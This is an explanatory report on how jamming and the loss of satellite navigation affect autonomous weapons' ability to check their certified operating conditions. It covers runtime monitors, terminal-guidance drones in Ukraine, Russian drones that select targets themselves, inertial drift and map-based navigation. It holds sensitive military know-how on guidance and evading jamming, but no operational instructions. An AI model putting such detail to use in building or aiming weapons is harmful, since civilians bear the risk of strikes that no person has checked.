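# How jamming and the loss of satellite navigation affect a weapon's ability to check its own operating conditions

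## What are a weapon's certified conditions, and what must it sense to stay inside them?

A weapon has autonomous functions when its software carries out part of an attack, such as flying to an area, recognising a target or steering onto it, without a person directing each step. Armed forces test and approve such weapons for use in a certain area, within a time limit, against a type of target, and in certain light and weather. Recognition software that worked well over open fields at noon may work badly over a town at dusk, and an officer who approved an attack in the fields has not judged whether to attack in the town. The approval therefore covers the weapon only while these conditions hold. Once the weapon is out of sight, its own sensors and software must do much of the checking.

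Those checks depend on signals. Electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt an opponent's equipment, interferes with several of these signals directly. Both sides in the war in Ukraine do this every day.

### Who sets the conditions

A weapon's certified conditions are the stated conditions for which the responsible authorities have tested, legally reviewed and approved it. There is usually no single certificate. The conditions come from safety qualification, operational testing, legal review and the limits a commander sets for a particular mission. In US practice, these are separate steps.

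In safety qualification, engineers look for ways a weapon could cause unintended harm through failure or interference. The current US directive on autonomous weapons ties design to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) described the military's safety boards as essentially certifying bodies whose work was not well integrated with development or other testing.

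The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to define the "operational space", collect evidence of performance across all of it, and plan for surroundings that could push the system beyond its expected bounds. The manual leaves formal certifications to the programme manager, under other instructions. Lawyers examine whether forces could lawfully use the weapon at all, a duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) discusses this duty in relation to AI.

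The commander's limits come last and change with every mission. Under the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon should complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it should end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) holds that users must account for foreseeable changes across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and that they can do so only under strict constraints.

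The weapon must stay within all these limits at once. Suppose the testers have evidence for daylight only, the lawyers assumed open country, and the commander allowed forty minutes. The weapon is inside its certified conditions only in daylight, in open country and within those forty minutes, even if no single document lists all three limits. Tate proposed something closer to a licence, in which an authority would permit use within parameters identified during testing, much as a driving licence covers a car but not a motorcycle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a related method, task-based certification, which clears a system for limited operations first and widens them later.

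Part of a weapon's certified conditions is what engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving, where the standard definition covers the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of geography, environment and time of day. An ODD describes where the technology works but not whether anyone authorised an attack there, so a weapon can be well inside its ODD and still outside its certified conditions.

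### The signals that would confirm them

Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which the American GPS is the best known) lets a receiver work out its position and the exact time by timing the arrival of radio signals from several satellites. Those signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so they are easy to disturb.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends false navigation signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position or time. Tate classes jamming as denial of information and spoofing as misleading input. The distinction matters for a weapon that checks its own conditions because jamming usually leaves a visible gap in the data, while spoofing produces wrong data in the normal format.

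The control link is the radio or cable connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the weapon. Jamming can cut a radio link, and the weapon then stops receiving information from people and sensors elsewhere. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal because it estimates position by adding up the weapon's measured accelerations and rotations from a known starting point. Radio jamming does not affect those measurements, but their small errors accumulate, so the position estimate gets worse over time.

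The 2012 version of the US directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already listed degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended engagements.

The table sets typical conditions against the signals that would confirm them.

| Condition | Signal that would confirm it | Interference that removes or corrupts the signal |
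|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted area | Position from GNSS, or from inertial navigation for a limited time | Jamming removes the GNSS position; spoofing falsifies it |
| Within the time limit | Onboard clock | Little, unless the clock takes its time from GNSS, which spoofing can shift |
| Permitted type of target | Camera, infrared or radar data, matched by recognition software | Smoke, glare, decoys; radar jamming |
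| Permitted light and weather | Image brightness, onboard sensors, or weather data sent over a link | Loss of the link; a dirty or dazzled camera |
| No civilians present | Onboard cameras, the operator's view of the video, reports from other observers | Loss of the link; anything that blocks the view |
| Authorisation still valid | Messages over the control link | Jamming of the link, which also blocks a cancellation |

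The rows differ in how much a good signal can establish. A clock is more or less enough to establish how much time has passed, but no sensor measures the absence of civilians. A camera can show that this condition has failed by detecting a person, but it can't confirm that the condition holds, because people it can't see may still be present.

### From a written limit to a monitor

A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether stated conditions still hold, and raises an alarm or restricts the system if they don't. The Pentagon's test guidebook describes the broader arrangement, runtime assurance, as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to steer the system to a safe condition. It also warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to characterise and to check in real time.

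In civil aviation, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, by Torens and Gupta of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists entries that an operational design domain (ODD) may contain: a permitted altitude range; lighting conditions; weather effects such as rain, snow and fog; and a geofence, which is a boundary stored in the vehicle's software that the vehicle must not cross. A time restriction might read "10 am to 2 pm".

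In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues turned such a list into working checks. They used a drone in place of an air taxi, with camera software to detect people on the landing pad. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll angles within 10 degrees of level. These limits follow from the software's training images, since people appear too small from higher up and too large from lower down.

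The engineers entered the limits in a modelling tool, which exported them as a structured text file with outer bounds and, for altitude, warning bounds at 25 and 45 metres. A script translated each bound into a "trigger" in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. (*A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) cites case studies of RTLola on DLR's unmanned aircraft and Volocopter's electric aircraft.) Somebody then had to match each abstract name, such as "flight altitude", to a column in the drone's log by hand. The log gave height above sea level, so the published triggers add 180 metres for the ground to the original limits of 20 and 50, and fire below 200 and above 230.

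That altitude column was in the file of GPS positions. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of a later version of the monitor that depended even more on satellite navigation. It calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain elevation at the drone's current position from the measured altitude, so a wrong horizontal position could also produce a wrong height. Of its four checks (geofence, altitude, velocity and camera angle), at least the geofence and altitude checks needed the GPS position, so losing one signal can prevent a monitor from checking several conditions that appear independent.

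The written operating conditions for those flights included daylight and good weather, but none of the four checks measured either directly. A separate monitor compared the brightness and other properties of the images with the training data. That monitors the recognition software, a task that *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from monitoring the operating conditions. The DLR engineers note that an ODD can name a "cobblestone" surface that no sensor on board can tell from concrete, and that a weather limit may require data from outside the aircraft. They conclude that if the sensor for a condition is missing or fails, nobody can determine the ODD, and the machine-learning component cannot be used safely.

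In twelve test flights in October 2022, the team deliberately left the ODD by flying as low as 10 metres and as high as 80, tilting the camera by 45 degrees and putting adhesive tape over the lens. A safety switch treated the detector's results as trustworthy only while both monitors' checks passed. None of the tests included interference with navigation, and the monitor always had a position to work with, which a weapon under jamming may not have.

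### Inside, outside, or unable to tell

DLR's geofence check outputs "inside", "close to the boundary" or "outside", and each output requires a known position. A weapon that may lose its signals needs three different outputs: known to be inside its certified conditions, known to be outside them, and unable to tell.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines these states exactly. The verdict is "true" if the condition holds in every course of events compatible with what the monitor has observed so far, "false" if it fails in all of them, and a question mark otherwise. If a weapon's estimated position is 300 metres inside a geofence and the maximum error is 100 metres, every possible true position is inside the boundary. If the maximum error grows to 500 metres, the state becomes "unable to tell", even though the estimate has not moved.

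Many monitors would miss that change. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* that most frameworks for this kind of monitoring treat sensor readings as exact, and that processing can amplify the errors. They extended the language behind RTLola so that each value carries its uncertainty. Their example is a warehouse robot that adds up measured distances, so its errors accumulate much as they do in inertial navigation. To avoid inconclusive verdicts, the live monitor raises an alarm only when more than 65 per cent of the range of possible positions lies beyond the limit. Because of this threshold, it raised no alarm in one run where the accurate verdict would have been "unable to tell". A later analysis of the whole record proved that the robot must have broken the limit at some point, because no single calibration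 error could reconcile all the readings with its having stayed within the limit.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an important class of conditions, a monitor that must answer correctly by a deadline needs a third state, "unknown", besides "compliant" and "violated". These are conditions whose violation can be detected only by combining evidence from at least two sources. Suppose a weapon's own position shows that it is approaching a village, and an observer elsewhere would report any civilians there. In one case there are civilians, but a jammer blocks the observer's report. In the other there are none, and the observer sends nothing. The weapon's monitor receives the same data in both cases, so if it can answer only "compliant" or "violated", it will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

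The proof does not apply when all the evidence arises in one place, as with a time limit and an onboard clock, or when the monitor can wait indefinitely. A missing message also becomes informative if messages have a guaranteed maximum delay, so the proposed remedy includes regular beacons and marks a source as unavailable when its beacon fails to arrive. In experiments with a simulated attack on a robot swarm's reporting, suppressing evidence never led the resulting protocol to declare compliance, but it led a simpler coordinator to do so three times.

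### A weapon that checks its own certificate

A monitor's result still has to lead to a decision. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposed in 2018 how a machine might make that decision. It defines "self-certification" as techniques for assessing whether a system remains within the bounds under which it was certified. The system detects that it has left those bounds, or is about to, and acts to keep the situation from getting worse, but it does not re-certify itself for new circumstances.

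The design has three main parts. A safety model holds the assumptions, limits and mitigations that engineers extract from the certification documents. A self model describes the system's components and how each should behave. An agent, the software's decision-making part, compares the two models and chooses what to do. Two further models cover the system's tasks and its interactions with people. Runtime monitors derived from the safety model alert the agent when a requirement fails. Fisher and colleagues expected engineers to write these monitors by hand at first, because safety documents are long, informal and hard to process automatically. The work would be even harder for a weapon, because its limits are spread across documents from several authorities.

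In one worked example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the user at least once per second. Its self model contains the rule that the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the health monitoring reports a damaged antenna, a runtime monitor infers that the aircraft can no longer send, and reports a violation. But the rule shows only that sending, receiving or both have failed, so the agent must next find out which. The status reports can continue if only reception has failed, but the aircraft may have to make an emergency landing if both have failed and there is no substitute.

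All of this assumes a correct report that the antenna is damaged. A hardware check would find nothing wrong with a jammed antenna. The agent can instead use its self model to detect some problems from the data. For example, if a sensor should deliver 20 readings per second and delivers 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned and disregard it. Fisher and colleagues concede that incorrect data arriving at the correct rate are often a harder problem, though the agent might recognise them if the self model also describes plausible data.

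Their example of bad data is a sensor that has lost its calibration, but an opponent who spoofs a receiver can choose errors that look plausible. The proof by Kekatos and colleagues does not cover spoofing either, because it assumes an adversary who can suppress or delay evidence but cannot forge it. Under that assumption, a monitor can avoid false answers by returning "unknown" when evidence is missing. But if a spoofed receiver reports a false position inside the geofence, on time and in the right format, no evidence is missing, and a monitor that relies on the receiver will return "known to be inside".

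## How did jamming in Ukraine push drones toward terminal autonomy?

The cheapest attack drones in Ukraine carry almost nothing that a runtime monitor could use. Instead, the pilot checks operating conditions by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming cut that video so often that engineers on both sides looked for ways to finish an attack without it. One answer was terminal autonomy, in which onboard software steers a weapon to its target in the last part of the flight, usually after a person has chosen the target.

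### A pilot, a camera and a radio link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone has four propellers and a forward-facing camera. The pilot steers by the camera's picture, shown in goggles. Most FPV drones are single-use, and the pilot flies them into the target, where a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms explodes. Jajcay (2025), who volunteered with an FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that the drones had no compass, GPS receiver or inertial navigation, to keep costs down. The pilot relied on his knowledge of the terrain and on spoken instructions from a navigator, who could usually see the drone's video and other reconnaissance.

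The pilot therefore depended on an unencrypted analogue radio signal, sometimes over 10 kilometres. Hills and buildings block the signal, and it fades as the drone descends, which is when the pilot most needs it. Up to a dozen teams might compete for a few frequencies. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of the team's sorties, and jammers that its own side switched on without warning did so on about another 3 per cent.

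Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for the center's paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large installations disrupt signals over wide areas, and portable jammers protect a single valuable vehicle or position within roughly 200 to 300 metres. Terminal autonomy is mainly an answer to the portable jammers, which cut a drone's link to its operator during the final approach.

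*Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. RUSI's summary gives the drone-loss figure as "UAV losses", with no breakdown by type or cause, although it follows two sentences about electronic warfare. Later writers have often treated it as the number lost to jamming. The trade site UAS Vision noted that the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers.

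It isn't clear which drones the officers meant. Newsweek presumed, in *Ukraine Drone Shops Cranking Out UAV Bombers, Spycraft and Mine Detectors* (2023), that the total included one-way attack drones, which are lost even when they hit their targets. In August 2023 the head of Ukraine's state communications service gave a far lower figure of 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month. Business Insider, in *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023), could not tell whether RUSI had overstated the losses or the officials were playing them down, though the two figures may also count different things.

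The estimate is also out of date. More than two years later, DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) still said that 10,000 drones a month were lost to "electronic warfare and other factors". By then Ukrainian factories had made nearly 2 million drones in one year, or over 160,000 a month. Jajcay's figure of 31 per cent comes from only one team, but it is better evidence of how jamming affects piloted drones because it has a clear denominator and a stated cause.

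### New frequencies and long cables

The most direct response was to switch to a frequency that the enemy was not jamming. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone struggled in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies. It attributed that design to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which had assumed little jamming. The German-made Vector reconnaissance drone scans for interference and switches frequency automatically. When Jajcay wrote in mid-2025, such equipment was still rare on FPV drones, which have to be cheap.

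Russia has also improved its drones' receivers. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reported that Kyiv needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone. But an analyst told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that any advantage in electronic warfare is temporary because the other side will eventually develop a countermeasure.

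A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin cable that it unwinds behind it, so radio jamming can't block them. A drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one in mid-2025, according to Jajcay, and several pilots he knew resisted using the fibre-optic drones. The cable can snag on an obstacle, and the drone can't easily circle or double back without tangling it.

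Many units accepted these drawbacks. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Kyiv Independent described Russia in 2026 as the heavier user and Ukraine as "far less reliant" on cable. Both reports can be right if the National Guard uses more of these drones than other Ukrainian forces, but a national figure is hard to give. Cost may limit the trend. The Kyiv Independent put a 50-kilometre spool at about $2,500, up from about $300, when a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

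Jamming also pushed drones toward cable control, which was more common than autonomy in at least one large Ukrainian force in 2026. The choice matters for certified conditions because a pilot using a cable can see the drone's video and call off the attack until the last moment, as long as the cable holds. Guidance software keeps the drone flying after the pilot has lost both the video and the ability to call off the attack.

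Terminal autonomy is attractive largely because it is cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera and a small computer board that fits common FPV drones and costs about $50 to $100. By comparison, one of Jajcay's sorties used roughly $500 in materiel. Autonomy also reduces the skill a pilot needs. Ukraine's basic FPV course took about five weeks, while instructors and companies told CSIS that soldiers learn the autonomous functions in a day or less.

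### From the pilot's switch to the impact

Drone manufacturers described VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used of these systems. Someone must enter a PIN before the mission to activate the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use that function. The pilot then flies toward the target area by video. The screen shows an enlarged view in one corner, along with the strength of the radio signal and its ratio to the background noise. When jamming drives that ratio close to zero, the pilot can switch to a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

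The pilot now searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, after which the software flies the drone. In The Fourth Law's version, the pilot flips one switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a moving truck. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as the view changes. A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections with the control stick while the link works, for example to steer toward thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone continues to the point it has locked onto.

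Video from a Ukrainian drone, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted, shows the pilot handing control to the drone. *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* (Euromaidan Press) reports that the signal drops out several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a message shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. Six seconds later, the drone has locked on and the on-screen label has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot still needs a working link to choose the target, so the mission might have failed if the link had been lost for good before lock-on.

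The distance the drone then flies alone varies widely. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, based partly on an interview with Bondar, puts it at the last 100 to 1,000 metres. CSIS reports that recognition software first worked from about 300 metres and now averages a kilometre in combat, with up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour, for example, covers 100 metres in under 4 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36. Locking on from outside a portable jammer's range makes the jammer much less useful, but it also lengthens the time when there may be nobody watching.

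Some systems can shift the aim point from the spot the pilot marked to an object they recognise. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes his system, whose memory bank holds types of object it has learned, such as cars and motorcycles. If he marks a point when the drone is 2 to 3 kilometres from a car, the software adjusts to the car. This probably corrects many small errors of aim. But the software also partly determines what the drone attacks, and if two vehicles stand close together, it may select the one the pilot did not intend.

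### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it had under contract. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, because the 10,000 included only drones that definitely used AI guidance. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million.

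That estimate described an ambition, and reports from 2025 suggest slower progress. In June the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, titled its assessment of both sides' efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In November, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones.

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of terminal autonomy software to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. He puts Ukrainian production at millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. Those totals include drones without the software, so they are only an upper limit on the number that have it.

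The best-known middle-strike drone is the American-developed Hornet. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives the class a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and a price in the thousands of dollars. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. RSIS calls the guidance semi-autonomous but does not state how much of the flight the software handles alone, a significant omission for a weapon with this range. The smallest models may already be losing their effectiveness. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, said in early December that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, can no longer disrupt logistics on either side.

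### Do they hit more often?

Most of the evidence for the claimed improvement comes from interviews. Besides CSIS and Jajcay, the sources include a 2024 Reuters article, carried by the Christian Science Monitor, that quotes a Ukrainian official. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) summarises an article that quotes "Michael", the commander of a National Guard drone unit called Typhoon.

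| Source | Piloted drones | With terminal autonomy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official in The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's statement; the 80% was a prediction |
| CSIS | 10–20%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with military organisations and companies; no count of sorties |
| Developers in Euromaidan Press | – | 80% | Developers' claim |
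| Michael in Euromaidan Press | 80% possible for a skilled pilot with a good setup | "Quite inconclusive" | A couple of field tests; his own judgement |
| Jajcay | 43% | – | His count of his own team's sorties |

CSIS puts the gain at three- to four-fold, which fits a starting point of 20 per cent. Compared with the highly skilled pilots in CSIS's interviews, the gain is 1.4- to 2.7-fold, and compared with the pilot Michael has in mind, there is none. The software seems to help inexperienced pilots most, which is still valuable to an army short of trained people.

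Jajcay's figures allow a rough test of the 70 to 80 per cent claim. If onboard guidance had saved every sortie his team lost to enemy jamming, and each drone had then hit its target and exploded, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent. That is about the most the software could gain by defeating enemy jamming alone. It could also prevent some pilot misses and some losses of signal near the ground, so the claim isn't absurd, but reaching that rate would require nearly everything to go right.

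Jajcay counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target and its charge went off. In about 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit but did not explode. He left out missions that the team refused because of weather, faults or interference, and including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. CSIS does not define success for its figure of 70 to 80 per cent, so it is unclear which of Jajcay's figures it should be compared with.

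Michael's objections are more specific and bear directly on certified conditions. In his unit's tests, the software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background. He found targets especially hard to acquire in summer, and expected the feature to be most useful against unarmoured vehicles and small groups of infantry on roads. Forbes added that the software tracked soldiers poorly in woodland and that low-resolution cameras limited it. Companies have since reported better results. The maker of the ZIR module, for example, advertises hits on vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres per hour. However, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* stated that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. A single hit rate for all seasons, backgrounds and targets would leave out differences that a tester would want to record as limits.

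### Drones that find their own targets

In all the systems described so far, a person picks the target and the software finishes the attack. Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike, and Bondar told Breaking Defense that the software relies on a human. If a weapon searches for its own target, however, no one has looked at that target before the attack begins.

Some Ukrainian companies are developing drones that can find targets on their own. ZIR's software detects targets automatically, and the company is working toward drones that can locate and attack targets inside a specified zone without communications. The Fourth Law was testing automatic targeting as the third of five steps toward full autonomy. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian aircraft in 2025, Ukraine said that the drones that lost their signal had used AI to find and hit their targets, according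 to a Business Insider report that ISW excerpted. This claim comes from the side that carried out the very successful attack, and it doesn't specify how much of the search people had planned beforehand.

The makers of Russia's Lancet, a loitering drone, advertised that it could identify and engage targets by itself. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security called those claims unverified in an analysis quoted by Breaking Defense. The evidence came mostly from operators' videos, in which a box followed the target under the words "target locked". The box shows that software has recognised something, but that software could be steering the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator. By February 2024 the feature had apparently disappeared. A year later Forbes reported that Russia seemed to have solved the problems and was using the lock in about a third of Lancet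 attacks. The Lancet is therefore a reasonable counterpart to Ukraine's terminal guidance, but weak evidence of a weapon choosing its own targets.

The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 provide stronger evidence. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that one "dome" of jamming now blocks satellite navigation over the city and another blocks radio control. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* reports him saying that this forces the drones to select targets with their onboard systems. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him saying that drones now hit Kyiv "practically 'at random'". The drone attack of 2 December killed at least 9 people in the capital and injured 49.

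He described the software more precisely in a Financial Times report, which *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* summarizes in Ukrainian. The drone continues its attack even when jamming cuts off its signals. The standard program keeps it searching for a target for as long as it has fuel, while a different algorithm makes it strike anywhere.

Beskrestnov's account deserves some weight, partly because it is awkward for the side that operates the jammers. But he also has a case to make. Stanovych (2026) reported in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* that he stressed that jamming can't shoot these drones down and that the missiles that can are all imported. Scattered impacts alone prove little, since a drone that picks out a building by camera and a drone that is lost may leave the same pattern on a map.

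An investigation of the designs by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the research firm Molfar found, by Kryzhanivska's summary, that Russia began developing the technology in 2023. It also found that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using widely available computers that cost about $100. Many more can navigate without satellites. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026), for example, describes how the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, compares the ground with stored map images. This kind of navigation can guide a drone to an area but does not select a target there. Together, the reports make it likely that Russia is using some drones that select targets themselves, but it is unknown how many there are or how well they tell one building from another.

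### What the module checks

The published description of VGI-9 mentions two checks. The PIN establishes that someone with the code activated the targeting function, and the signal display shows the pilot how well the radio link is working. CSIS describes no check that the drone is still inside a permitted area, that a time limit has not passed, or that the target's surroundings have not changed since the pilot locked on, and neither do the accounts of The Fourth Law's module, Mex's system or the drone in the intercepted video. Manufacturers may well keep some features secret, but nothing public shows that a drone breaks off its attack because one of these conditions no longer holds.

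ZIR comes closest, because its planned missions have a specified zone, but CSIS does not explain what the software does when the drone's position becomes uncertain. The cheapest FPV drones, like those Jajcay flew, have no position data to compare with a boundary, and adding a camera module for terminal guidance does not by itself provide it. The module's computer could at least enforce a time limit.

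The module continuously measures whether it can still find the target in the picture. This doesn't show whether the attack remains within its limits. In the 36 seconds of the earlier example, a truck at 64 kilometres per hour can travel 640 metres, far enough to leave open fields and enter a village, and the drone will follow it there if the tracking works as intended.

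## How long can a weapon know where it is without satellite navigation?

A weapon that carries a satellite receiver and inertial sensors can compare its position with a boundary, which the cheapest FPV drones can't do. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, the weapon's software can detect the loss, though it might not detect spoofing. After that, the weapon has only an estimate of its position. How long the estimate stays accurate enough depends on the weapon's instruments, the ground below and the distance to the boundary.

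### The containment test

Aviation engineers express the uncertainty of a position estimate as a protection level, a computed radius around the estimate that contains the true position except with a stated small probability. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) explain that designers set an alert limit, the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The aircraft can rely on the estimate while the protection level is below that limit. If the level rises above the limit, a monitor marks the system as unavailable, and the aircraft has to depend on other instruments.

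For a weapon with a geofence, the distance to the boundary takes the place of the alert limit. The weapon can confirm that it is inside the area only while its estimated position is inside the boundary by more than the protection level. It can confirm that it has left only if its estimated position is outside by more than the protection level. Otherwise, it cannot confirm which side of the boundary it is on.

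A protection level is usually much larger than the published accuracy figure. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, a fact sheet on a kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones, gives a "circular error probable", the radius within which half the bombs land. It is 5 metres or less with GPS, and 30 metres or less without GPS for flights of up to 100 seconds. If the misses without GPS followed a bell curve, equally wide in every direction, a circle containing all but 1 in 100,000 of them would have a radius of about 122 metres, so the margin for a containment test would be about four times the published figure.

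### How inertial errors grow

An inertial system has accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Suppose an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, *b*. Adding up the accelerations gives a velocity error of *bt* after *t* seconds, and adding up the velocities gives a position error of ½*bt*².

Gyroscope errors affect position less directly. An accelerometer also responds to gravity, and VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?* explains that the software must subtract gravity using its estimate of the vehicle's orientation. If the gyroscope drifts at ε radians per second, that estimate is tilted by an angle ε*t* after *t* seconds. The software then subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction and treats the remainder, about *g*ε*t*, as real acceleration. Integrating this twice gives a position error of about (1/6)*g*ε*t*³.

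For example, an accelerometer bias of 0.001 g and a gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour would produce position errors of about 18 metres and 17 metres after 60 seconds. The gyroscope error soon becomes the larger of the two, because it grows with the cube of time. Suppose a weapon loses its signal 500 metres inside a boundary and flies parallel to it. If the errors add, they reach 500 metres after about 166 seconds, and the weapon could then be at the boundary. Nearly three quarters of the error at that point comes from the gyroscope.

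The combined error can serve as a protection level only if the instruments stay within the assumed bias and drift, except with the stated small probability, and if the weapon had the correct position, velocity and orientation when the signal disappeared. A velocity error of 1 metre per second at that moment would add 166 metres over the same period. This is why the Air Force's 30-metre figure applies only if the aircraft gives the bomb GPS-quality data before release.

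The table extends the illustration to better and worse instruments.

| Accelerometer bias | Gyroscope drift | Combined error after 60 seconds | Combined error after 5 minutes | Time to use up 500 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 g | 100° an hour | 350 m | 26 km | 69 seconds |
| 0.001 g | 10° an hour | 35 m | 2.6 km | 166 seconds |
| 0.0001 g | 1° an hour | 3.5 m | 260 m | 6 minutes |
| 0.00001 g | 0.1° an hour | 0.3 m | 26 m | 14 minutes |

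Making both instruments ten times better only slightly more than doubles the time. Going from the top row to the bottom makes them a thousand times better and extends the time about twelvefold.

Manufacturers sort inertial sensors into consumer, industrial, tactical and navigation grades, but the industry has no agreed definitions of these grades, according to VectorNav. A tester would therefore need the measured errors of the specific unit, which can be large if the unit is cheap. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) reports an average error of over 150 metres after 60 seconds in an example system. Adding magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field, cut this to around 5 metres. Sensors have improved since 2007, but their errors still accumulate.

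### Matching pictures to maps

To stop its position error from growing, the weapon needs a new fix from an outside source. Several methods provide one by comparing sensor readings with a stored map. According to the Belfer Center policy paper *Navigating Without GPS*, the American Tomahawk cruise missile had a system in 1986 that matched camera images to stored scenes.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its middle-strike drones use the same principle. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that the software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the landscape with satellite images loaded before the flight. The article gives no accuracy figures, so the best evidence comes from researchers who publish their tests.

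*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a way to locate a drone from the arrangement of buildings, which changes less with light and season than their appearance. A neural network marks the buildings in pictures from a downward-facing camera, and the software joins successive pictures into a small map. It draws triangles between neighbouring buildings and searches a public database of building outlines for triangles with similar angles, sizes and building shapes. Each match counts as a vote for a position, and correct matches collect in one place while wrong ones tend to scatter.

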